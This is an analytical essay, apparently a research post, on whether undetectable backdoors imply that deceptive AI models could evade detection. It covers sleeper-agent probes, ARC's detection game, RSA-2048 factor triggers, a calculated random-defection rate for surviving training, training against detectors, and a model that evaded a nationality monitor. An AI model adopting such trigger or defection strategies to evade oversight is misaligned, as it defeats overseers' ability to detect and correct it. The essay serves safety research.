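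Gradient descent fails to learn the functions that cryptographers use, but it also fails on many simpler ones. For example, it can't learn a 100-bit parity, which anyone can find from little more than 100 examples by solving them as linear equations. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to build something like a signature check by accident, since a half-built check gives no better answers than none and so provides no gradient to follow.

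We also shouldn't expect training to find a usable key in honestly drawn random weights, because the hardness assumptions rule that out for any efficient algorithm. Even if training did produce a signature check, nobody would hold the signing key.

However, the parity argument applies only to a model that must learn the rule from labelled examples of it. A model that has learned arithmetic for other reasons can use it for new purposes. For example, a language model that can multiply long numbers can check whether two numbers multiply to a third, even if it never trained on that question.

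### Deceptive models have no labelled triggers

This gap matters for deceptive alignment. In Kaneko's setting, the trigger rule exists before training, and the model learns it from the labels. In deceptive alignment, any such rule would arise from the training itself. Developers don't label situations as suitable for defection, and the training data may include no situations in which the model defects.

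ARC gives a reason to expect that ordinary training wouldn't produce such a backdoor. If training data grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a billion weights would train on around a billion examples. If it defected on many more than one input in a billion, it would do so repeatedly during training, and the training would correct it. The deceptive models that survive would be those whose triggers almost never appear in training.

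If the sample contains no triggers, the first half of Kaneko's result doesn't help the developer. Retraining with the same data and random numbers would produce the same deceptive model, which would still behave well on every input the developer thought to try. Retraining with different random numbers might produce an honest model, or a deceptive one that defects under different conditions.

The other half of the argument is that training can't install an unlearnable rule from labelled examples. But a deceptive model might instead work out from its general knowledge when it would be safe to defect, just as a person can plan for a situation they have never been in. In that case, the difficulty of learning a rule from examples wouldn't limit which rule the model could use. ARC makes the related point that the trigger in its run-time game is random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would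 depend on careful internal reasoning.

The theorem leaves the question of deceptive alignment mostly open. It rules out one way training could lead to cryptographic hiding, through labels that someone supplies, but people worried about deceptive alignment never had that route in mind.

### Networks that are already hard to read

A deceptive model may not need cryptography if nobody can understand ordinary networks. ARC considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the punctured, obfuscated circuit used to defeat run-time detection. It finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, behaving differently in a few special situations for reasons too tangled for people to see. Most networks are still largely opaque to researchers, so ARC argues that obfuscation should count as a possible problem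 in practice.

*Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, a personal web page, points out that any backdoor somebody inserts by fine-tuning could also have arisen by coincidence in regular training. Searching the weights for it would be the same task in either case. The page proves that one version of this task, deciding whether any input can push a given network's output above a threshold, is as hard as 3-SAT.

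The proof translates a 3-SAT puzzle into a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. For each input x, four units together contribute

max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, −x − 1)

which reaches its highest value, 1, only when x is exactly 1 or −1. These two values stand for "true" and "false". One more unit for each clause of the puzzle subtracts 1 if the inputs make the clause false. With n inputs, the output can therefore reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, and anyone who could always tell whether it does so could solve every such puzzle.

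This hardness applies to worst-case networks, and training might rarely produce anything like them. The page treats finding backdoors in typical trained networks as a separate task, and reports a conjecture that this task is easy. If the conjecture is right, we can learn little from the proof about models that nobody tampered with.

Difficulty in reading a network is also much weaker protection than formal obfuscation, which defeats every feasible test, including tests that require no understanding of the network. Difficulty in reading only stops people who are trying to follow the computation, so a simple test can still work. Anthropic's researchers didn't know how their sleeper agents computed anything, yet a direction built from one question separated the dangerous prompts from the safe ones.

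Developers might remove such traces without meaning to. If they penalise a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception, the training could make the model honest, or it could remove only the signs and leave the deception in place. The second happened when Khilar trained backdoors against a detector, although Khilar intended that result. A defender of the approach could reply that the detector only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, when nothing in the model is yet trying to defeat it. The remaining risk would be overfitting to the detector, which is a more familiar problem. This reply holds only if developers use the detector early enough and it doesn't miss the beginnings of deception.

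### Waiting for the factors of RSA-2048

Paul Christiano, first author of the paper on the run-time detection game, has described a hidden behaviour that would defeat testing without any obfuscation. A model would behave well until it saw the two large prime factors of RSA-2048, and then behave badly. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring competition, for which MathWorld (2003) listed a prize of $200,000.

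Christiano used the example to show a weakness of adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave so that developers can train the misbehaviour away. Even if the second system understood the model perfectly, it might fail, because it would have to factor RSA-2048 to find an input that triggers the misbehaviour. The model can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication.

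The same property made the signature backdoor unelicitable, but here no one has to hold a key. The rule stays inactive until outside events produce the trigger. Nobody could have installed this rule with labelled examples, because every example of a trigger would have to contain the factors. A model could arrive at the rule only by combining things it knew for other reasons.

The factors would also be more reliable evidence of elapsed time than a date in a prompt. A tester can type any year, as Anthropic's researchers did with 2024, but if nobody could factor RSA-2048 while the model was in training, a correct factorisation proves that time has passed since then. It doesn't prove that the model isn't being tested, because developers can put the factors into their tests once they are public, and whoever finds them first can test models privately before publishing.

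Recent factoring records show how this protection can expire. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, an 862-bit number, on 3 September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher then used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number from the same competition. If a model had learned to misbehave only when shown the factors of RSA-896, testers could not have triggered that behaviour before that September, but now anyone could do so by copying the factors into a prompt.

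Ordinary computers are still far from being able to factor RSA-2048. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, listed it as unbroken on 1 December 2026 and estimated that the best classical method would need about 35 billion times as much work as it did for RSA-896. If the cost of factoring halved every year, it would take 35 years for RSA-2048 to cost as little to factor as RSA-896 did in 2026. Better algorithms could shorten that time. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports two algorithmic improvements, which leave 2048-bit keys secure. A quantum computer could suddenly make RSA-2048 breakable. The website cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than a million imperfect quantum bits would be enough, though the largest number it lists as factored by the relevant quantum method is 21. In late November the German cybersecurity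 agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence for it.

### Describing the trigger instead of producing it

Christiano's proposed remedy is to give the searching system an easier job. Instead of producing the input, it only has to describe one, such as "a message that contains the factors of RSA-2048". A second check then examines the model's internals to judge what it would do. The description gives a lower limit on the overall risk:

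Pr[misbehaviour in use] ≥ Pr[the situation arises] × Pr[misbehaviour, if it arises]

If there is a 1% chance that the model meets the factors while in use, and a 90% chance that it would then misbehave, the overall risk is at least 0.9%. The estimate also excludes triggers that will never occur. For example, a model could misbehave only when given a text whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. Such a text almost certainly exists, although nobody has proved it, but no one is ever likely to find one. A useful trigger must be something testers can't produce now but that is still likely to appear later.

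The second probability is the hard one to estimate, because someone has to understand the model well enough to predict its behaviour on an input that nobody can write down. Formal obfuscation would prevent that understanding, and informal obfuscation might too.

Another suggestion is to let the searching system edit the model slightly. If part of the network says "if these are the factors, misbehave", a small edit could remove the condition and expose the misbehaviour. This works only if corrupting an honest model would take a much larger edit. But an honest model may have good reasons to represent hostile behaviour, such as predicting what an opponent will do, and a small edit might make it behave that way itself. A deceptive model with a well-obfuscated condition might need a very large edit, so the method could flag the wrong model.

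### Whether a model would bother

All of this assumes a model that has long-term goals, knows about the factoring competition and is willing to pass up every earlier opportunity, perhaps for decades. Nothing in the experiments described so far comes close to such a model. When TrojAI's researchers built environments that rewarded a much simpler treacherous turn, ordinary training didn't produce one.

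A deceptive model could also use a cruder strategy that needs no trigger. It could defect at random, rarely enough that it would probably get through training. Suppose the training gives it n chances to defect, its later use gives it m, and a single defection during training leads to its correction. If it wants to maximise its chance of surviving training and then defecting at least once, it should choose a rate that makes the probability of defecting at some point during use

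m / (m + n)

If the model later handles only as many situations as developers checked (m = n), it has a 50% chance of getting through training and a 50% chance of defecting afterwards, so the plan works one time in four. But if developers check a thousand situations and the model then handles a million similar ones, the plan works about 99% of the time. Waiting for the factors of RSA-2048 would be safer for the model during training, but it gains little by waiting when use greatly exceeds testing.

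## What do undetectable backdoors show about deceptive models?

Nobody has shown that ordinary training can produce a cryptographically hidden backdoor, so the proofs don't establish that a deceptive model would escape detection. They may still refute something people believe about deception, depending on what exactly the belief is. "We can detect deceptive models" could mean any of the following:

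- Some feasible method detects every deceptive model, however it came about.
- Some feasible method detects the deceptive models that ordinary training would produce.
- Existing detectors find the hidden behaviours that researchers have implanted by the methods tried so far.

The cryptographic constructions bear directly only on the claim about every deceptive model, which a single counterexample would refute. The claim about implanted behaviours depends on experimental results, and some of these are already exceptions to it. Khilar's penalty hid triggers that had been easy to read, and the AuditBench agent failed in more than three quarters of its runs against the hardest group of models.

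A developer mostly needs to know about the models that ordinary training would produce, which neither the proofs nor the experiments address directly. The usual argument for extending the experimental results to these models is that no model can deceive without some readable internal sign. Undetectable backdoors threaten this argument. If they defeat it, there is one less reason to think that deceptive models produced by ordinary training would show such a sign, though they still might.

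### Is a flipped loan decision deception?

One objection is that Snoogle's loan classifier isn't deceiving anyone, because it has no aims and no concept of a bank. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind adapt a scale from animal research that makes this objection more precise. A stick insect deceives passively, because its body looks like a twig whatever it does. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would act differently if the opponent seemed likely to call. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda call this last kind complex or tactical deception, and it is the kind that worries them.

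A backdoored classifier ranks no higher on this scale than the opossum. Every undetectability proof is therefore compatible with the belief that tactical deception always leaves a readable sign.

But the same objection applies to the sleeper agents. *Difficulties* points out that they may also be carrying out a conditioned response, and a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the sleeper-agent results looked more like "normal backdoor research". If a conditioned response isn't deception, the probe's 99.3% isn't evidence about detecting deception. Anyone who counts the sleeper agents as evidence but dismisses the cryptographic backdoors has to explain the difference. They could reasonably say that a sleeper agent is at least a language model with some representation of danger and helpfulness, which a loan classifier lacks. That makes it a closer stand-in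 for a deceptive model, though the resemblance may still be weak.

It can be hard to tell which kind of deception a model is engaged in. *Difficulties* discusses a model that researchers trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications and then decide on them. The rewards favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda expect that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say it would take an investigation to find out.

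Their suggested test is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes to match. A dog that whines to be let out to play, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, has probably just learned that whining works. If a sleeper agent kept inserting security holes after reading that an expert would check every line, that would similarly suggest a conditioned response.

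Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's sleeper-agent work, defends building models with implanted behaviour in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI risk. He argues that people spent years debating dangerous AI behaviour without any system capable of it, and that researchers can now build the behaviour they fear and study it, much as biologists use model organisms. This seems a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't show which of their properties carry over to models that nobody built to be deceptive.

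We can also answer the objection about the classifier by hiding a more sophisticated computation, because the argument that Kalavasis and colleagues used for obfuscated networks doesn't depend on what the hidden part computes. Suppose a deceptive model works out on every prompt whether to defect, and decides to do so only when the prompt contains the kind of secret seed that activates their backdoor. Until then, it gives exactly the same output as a certain honest model. If both models are padded to the same size and obfuscated, the argument implies that no feasible test can distinguish them, however much scheming the deceptive model does.

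This refutes the claim about every deceptive model, at least for static detection, if the cryptographic assumptions hold and such a model could exist. It requires somebody to obfuscate the model and honest developers to obfuscate theirs too. The deceptive model must also wait for a particular secret string, which would be odd unless somebody designed it to.

### Why more of the same evidence may not help

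The experiments on sleeper agents have a different weakness, which a small calculation brings out. Take two explanations of the probe's success. One is that *deception leaves a trace*, so that any model about to defect represents this prominently. The other is that *the insertion method leaves a trace*, and deception in general need not. Suppose we start out thinking them equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a new result:

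new odds = old odds × Pr[result, if deception leaves the trace] / Pr[result, if insertion leaves the trace]

Now somebody makes another sleeper agent by the same method, and the probe works. This had a 99% probability under both explanations, so the odds are multiplied by 0.99/0.99 and stay even, as they do after ten more successes.

Repeated successes do rule out some other explanations, which may be why they feel persuasive. Suppose we had also allowed a 20% chance that the original result was a fluke, leaving 40% for each of the other two explanations. If it was a fluke, the probe would work on any further model only half the time. After five successes, the probability of a fluke falls below 1% and the other two rise to nearly 50% each. Our confidence that deception leaves a trace has risen from 40%, but further successes of this kind can't raise it past 50%.

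Testing the probe with a different insertion method can provide much more evidence. Suppose researchers produce the same deceptive behaviour in a way that shouldn't leave the old method's trace. If deception itself leaves the trace the probe detects, the probe should still work 99% of the time. If the old method left it, the probe might work only 30% of the time, perhaps because the new method sometimes leaves a trace of its own. Starting from even odds, one success would raise the probability that deception leaves a trace to 77% (odds of 0.99/0.30, or about 3.3 to 1). One failure would lower it to about 1.4% (odds of 0.01/0.70, or 1 to 70). The failure counts for more because it would be very unlikely if deception itself left a trace.

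Real results are rarely this clear. Wen and colleagues tested a probe on models that had become misleading through flawed rewards rather than insertion, and it barely beat guessing. But those models may simply have been wrong, in which case the probe had nothing to find. Suppose this failure had a 60% chance if deception leaves a trace, and a 90% chance if only insertion does. Even odds would then become 2 to 3, and the probability that deception leaves a trace would fall from 50% to 40%. Someone who was sure the models didn't represent their answers as false would expect the probe to fail under both explanations, and shouldn't change their estimate at all. People can therefore accept the same reported numbers and still disagree about how much the result matters. When a reader raised the result on a forum, Anthropic's researchers answered that their own work was "just a single datapoint"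 on the sleeper agents.

Some detectors can't help decide between the explanations. The Microsoft scanner discussed earlier, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on extracting poisoned training examples that the model has memorised. Its successes are what we would expect if insertion leaves a trace. Its failure on a deceptive model that had never trained on poisoned examples would also be unsurprising, whether or not deception leaves some other trace.

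Another reader of Anthropic's results proposed a better experiment: train a sleeper agent with a penalty whenever a linear probe could separate its triggered activations from its normal ones. If the training failed, or worked only by making the model a much less capable sleeper agent, the reader would be far more hopeful that probes could catch naturally occurring deception. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes a penalty of this kind that defeats activation monitors on simple backdoors. But someone who expects deception to leave a trace could reply that those backdoors were conditioned responses, which never needed one. Answering this objection would require an experiment on a model that changes its behaviour according to what it thinks its overseers believe.

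Prompting a model to act deceptively wouldn't avoid the problem either. Boxo warns in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* that a probe tested on such a model may pick up signs of the prompting rather than of deceptive thinking.

### Training as the attacker

ARC tried to learn about deceptive models from theory instead, by treating them as a special kind of backdoor. In the run-time detection game, an attacker turns a clean model into a backdoored one, and a defender has to decide whether the input in front of it is the trigger. ARC's analogy, with a row added for the attacker, looks like this:

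| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| The usual inputs | The situations that training presents |
| The clean model | A model that cooperates everywhere |
| The backdoored model | A model that cooperates only in training |
| The trigger | A clue that training is over |
| The attacker | The training process |

The analogy is strained in the last row. Ordinary training has no information about which detector the developer will use, and it isn't designed to defeat one. ARC describes a dilemma. An attacker with no restrictions always wins, which would make the game uninformative, but any restriction we choose may be unrelated to the limits on training.

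ARC chose to require that the trigger be random. It admits that this is the flaw in the analogy, since a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its reasoning about its situation. A random trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, but a deceptive model might look for something that doesn't, such as news of an event that happened after training ended.

These two departures from reality have opposite effects. Because training isn't an adversary, the game's impossibility results may be too pessimistic about ordinary models. Because the trigger isn't random, its successful defences may be too optimistic. ARC draws four conclusions:

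1. Under worst-case assumptions, no feasible method can tell whether a model is deceptively aligned by examining the model alone.
2. Regularisation, which pushes a model towards simpler or more typical behaviour, might in practice catch a deceptive model as it defects, or stop it from being deceptive. This depends on the kind of regularisation.
3. Under worst-case assumptions, catching the defection at run time is also infeasible.
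4. Information about how the model was trained might make run-time detection feasible, even under those assumptions.

The two impossibility results concern every model that somebody could build, so they count against the claim that some feasible method can detect every deceptive model. The two hopeful conclusions matter more for ordinary training, but both are hedged, and ARC doubts that its own best-developed defence would work in that setting.

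### Relearning the same deception

That defence is relearning, in which new models are trained on the suspect model's answers and then vote on whether to flag an input. It works in the game because the backdoored model is an unusual one that someone had to construct, while a newly trained model is likely to be normal.

Deceptive alignment is supposed to arise from learning. Suppose that 70% of the models a certain kind of training produces are deceptive, and that all of these defect on the same clue. If the bank trains 101 new models independently, about 71 will be deceptive and will give the same answer as a deceptive suspect when the clue appears, so the vote will almost never flag the suspect. If only 30% of models are deceptive, about 30 will give the same answer as the suspect, and the vote will almost always flag it. The vote can therefore catch a deceptive model of a kind that training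 rarely produces, but it will miss one of a kind that training usually produces, which is the more worrying case.

Christiano and colleagues call defences that rely on learning "unsatisfying" for this reason. They also consider replacing the suspect model with one drawn at random, where a candidate's probability falls exponentially as it disagrees more with the suspect, and think this is more promising but has similar problems. ARC also worries more broadly that regularisation may make deception more likely. A model that pursues a goal by working out the consequences of its actions has one general strategy that covers many situations, whereas a model that cooperates out of habit might need many narrower rules. If regularisation pushes training towards the more general solution, it could select the deceptive model.

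ARC suggests several changes to the game that might make it more realistic. One would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as the trigger meets some formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Another would limit the attacker's computing power. A third would show the defender every step of the attacker's computation, just as a developer can observe every step of its own training run.

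### The case that deception must leave a trace

A deceptive model has to work out when to defect. In the standard picture, as Mark Xu, a co-author of the paper on the detection game, describes it in AXRP (2023), the model constantly checks whether it could defect without being caught. The answer is always no during training, and at some point after training it becomes yes. This check has to happen on nearly every input and influence what the model writes, and it has to happen somewhere in the network, where a developer can see every activation. Anthropic gives essentially this reason for trying probes, suggesting that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid "thinking" about deception.

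This argument is better than it may look, because it doesn't apply to the cryptographic backdoor that seems to contradict it. The pancake backdoor contains no step that checks for a trigger. The network adds up cosines as it always does, and its decision flips because the key holder chose beforehand what to add to the application. Defection probes wouldn't solve the problem that Goldwasser and colleagues posed in 2022, because a probe needs a trigger to react to and the 2022 proofs concern testers who have none. Even with a trigger, the probe would have no decision to defect to detect. A deceptively aligned model has no key holder to prepare its inputs, so it has to make that decision itself.

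Outputs may also be a worse guide than activations. Anthropic's researchers asked a sleeper agent whether it was doing something dangerous and gave it a private scratchpad to think in. It usually wrote something like "I shouldn't reveal my true goal" and then answered no. Its answers were no better than chance at detecting which prompts would lead to insecure code, while the probe was almost perfect on the same kind of model. The researchers had trained this model on examples of deceptive reasoning, so its scratchpads aren't independent evidence that it was scheming. But the experiment does show that a model's activations can be used to detect behaviour that its answers don't reveal.

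A commenter on Nanda's essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) adds that this gap could be wider in commercial models, because companies train a chatbot heavily to sound friendly and do much less to shape its activations. If so, the activations might be more trustworthy than the text. Nanda once believed that faking thoughts would be much harder than faking words, and that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, was therefore the realistic way to build highly reliable safeguards. He still finds the reasoning compelling but no longer thinks interpretability will provide that reliability.

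### A computation can exist without being readable

The fact that a model performs a computation does not mean we can read it. Any two different prompts produce different activations, whether or not the model defects on either. A detector needs a difference that all the defecting prompts share, in a form it can pick out.

Suppose two of a model's activations are each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the model will defect exactly when the two differ. A detector that multiplied them would never make a mistake, because the product is −1 when the model will defect and 1 when it won't. But every linear probe on these two numbers has an AUROC of 50%, because whatever weights it uses, its scores for defecting prompts are distributed symmetrically around zero, and so are its scores for safe prompts.

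A defender can fairly reply that, in such a simple example, the network has to combine the two numbers before it can act on them, so a probe in a later layer would succeed. In general, the information must eventually affect the output, but it may become readable only just before the model acts. With the language-switching trigger, for example, probes classified the text as English through most of the network. If defection takes a different form each time, even the last layer may show only an ordinary next word.

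The obfuscated circuit from the detection game is the extreme case. The defender sees the trigger, the whole circuit and every intermediate value, yet has no feasible way to tell that the circuit treats the trigger differently from all other inputs. This disproves the general principle that anyone who watches a system closely enough can feasibly read whatever it computes. However, the construction relies on the clean model's answers looking like coin tosses, so that a reversed answer doesn't look wrong, whereas insecure code can look wrong to a competent reviewer.

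Mathematics has milder examples that nobody designed to hide anything. Paul Christiano discusses some in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* To find out whether every worker can have a different job, we can make a table with a random number wherever a worker can do a job and a zero everywhere else. The determinant, a single number computed from the table, is almost certainly non-zero if a suitable assignment exists and always zero if none does. It depends on which assignments are possible, but we can compute it without finding any of them.

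Christiano's main example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, we pick a random number a below n, raise it to the power n, divide by n and check whether the remainder is a. Every prime passes for every a, but so do a few numbers that aren't prime, such as 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number can therefore pass for two different reasons, and the test doesn't show which one applies. A better test can distinguish these numbers from primes. Dividing 2 to the power 140 by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing 67 squared by 561 leaves a remainder of 1. When n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 are 1 and n − 1, so 561 isn't prime. But there is no obvious way to get the better test by inspecting the Fermat test, and mathematicians had the Fermat test for a long time before they found a good replacement.

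Christiano worried about a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. It might predict smiling faces because people will be happy or because somebody will feed the cameras a fake picture, and inspecting the model might not reveal which. He knew of no example in which two clearly different mechanisms were impossible to tell apart efficiently. Even so, he gave only about a 20% chance that a formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out such tampering.

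He also considered the reply that it would be very strange for an AI to fake the picture competently without in any sense knowing that it was doing so. If the cameras are secure enough that nobody could tamper with them by accident, then a system that succeeds must be *trying* to, and a detector might be able to find whatever in it does the trying. This reply seems even stronger for deceptive alignment. A deceptive model has to treat training and its aftermath differently, whereas the Fermat test treats 561 and a prime alike. The model must therefore contain an efficient way of telling training from its aftermath, though it is uncertain whether anyone else can extract it.

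### Looking for a deception variable

In *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* (2025), Eleni Angelou and Lewis Smith question the assumption that a model's internals will contain something suitable for a detector to extract. Saying that a model "believes" or "intends" something describes it as an agent, while describing its activations and circuits explains how it calculates. Sometimes the two descriptions match neatly, as when a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. But deception might consist of many simpler states, or the network might represent it in several overlapping ways.

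Deception might also be a pattern that emerges from the whole model, which would be the hardest case. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to unmask an attack by another. An opponent can learn to expect them, but the program needn't contain anything that represents a discovered attack, because each one can come separately out of the search. *Difficulties* uses this example but acknowledges that language models probably don't work in exactly this way. Its more extreme example is a model that is just an enormous table of stored answers, where no detector could learn from some lies how to recognise others. Such a table would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe even to replace GPT-3, so the example shows only that unreadable deception is logically possible.

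One commenter thought that Angelou and Smith were dismissing useful methods because they were imperfect. Researchers have already found cases where a model represents a statement as true while asserting something else, and a detector that catches some lies is useful even without a general theory of intentions. Smith largely agreed, conceding that a probe trained on a particular bad behaviour might not need such a theory, and that perhaps he should have given more weight to the possibility that deception has a simple internal counterpart. But he didn't accept that catching lies would be enough, because somebody can mislead by saying whatever the listener wants to hear, without knowing or caring whether it is true. Angelou added that even if every dangerous state has a readable counterpart, researchers may not find it before models are capable enough to deceive them.

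*Difficulties* describes an easily readable trace that existed when the paper came out in November 2025. Models that deceived strategically in tests reliably wrote out their plans in the reasoning they produced before answering, apparently because they couldn't carry out anything so complicated otherwise. But according to *Difficulties*, more capable models may be able to do more of this reasoning without writing it down, or may write it in a form that a monitor can't follow.

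### Worst-case hiding needs a designer

Even if all of this is true, defenders of detection have a strong reply. Every provably undetectable backdoor has a designer who picks a secret, samples the weights to fit it, or punctures and obfuscates a circuit. Gradient descent involves no such deliberate design, and even ARC thinks it is unlikely to produce anything so precise. On this view, the existence of an undetectable deceptive model would be no more relevant to ordinary training than unbreakable codes are to whether we can understand an unfamiliar language.

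This seems right as a reply to anyone who cites the proofs as evidence that trained models hide their deception, but it doesn't show that trained models are readable. People can take centuries to decipher an unfamiliar language, and some inscriptions remain unread.

Most of Nanda's reasons for doubt don't depend on anyone having planted the deception. Current tools describe a network's workings with substantial errors, and even a thorough search that finds no deception could have missed some. A commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another answered that existing explanations typically account for no more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they cover. Nanda thought the idea might help if it could be made to work, but he doubted that the 99.9% would be safe, because many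 rules that each make sense could combine into something nobody expected. Dávid Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, raises a related difficulty in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025). Once we accept that some of what happens in a network has no explanation, it becomes unclear which unexplained behaviour should worry us. A 2026 reply from ARC says that its answers to most of his questions are now much clearer and easier to prove wrong, but doesn't promise that he will find them comforting.

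Developers may unintentionally take on the designer's role if they train a model against a detector, and a sufficiently capable model might try to disguise its own reasoning. Nanda puts the chance that a superintelligence could hide something harmful from people who understood it almost completely at more than 0.1%, which is too high for the level of safety he has in mind. The cryptographic proofs don't show how much control a model could have over its own activations, because in all of them somebody outside the model does the hiding.

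Records of the training run are also more useful when there is no designer, because nobody is withholding a secret key that would make them understandable. ARC's fourth conclusion is therefore more promising for deceptive alignment than for sabotage. ARC currently plans to follow a model through training and detect new structure as it forms. So far it has an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output directly from its weights, more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. Its accuracy is averaged over many possible settings of the weights, so it could still be badly wrong about the particular weights that training produces.
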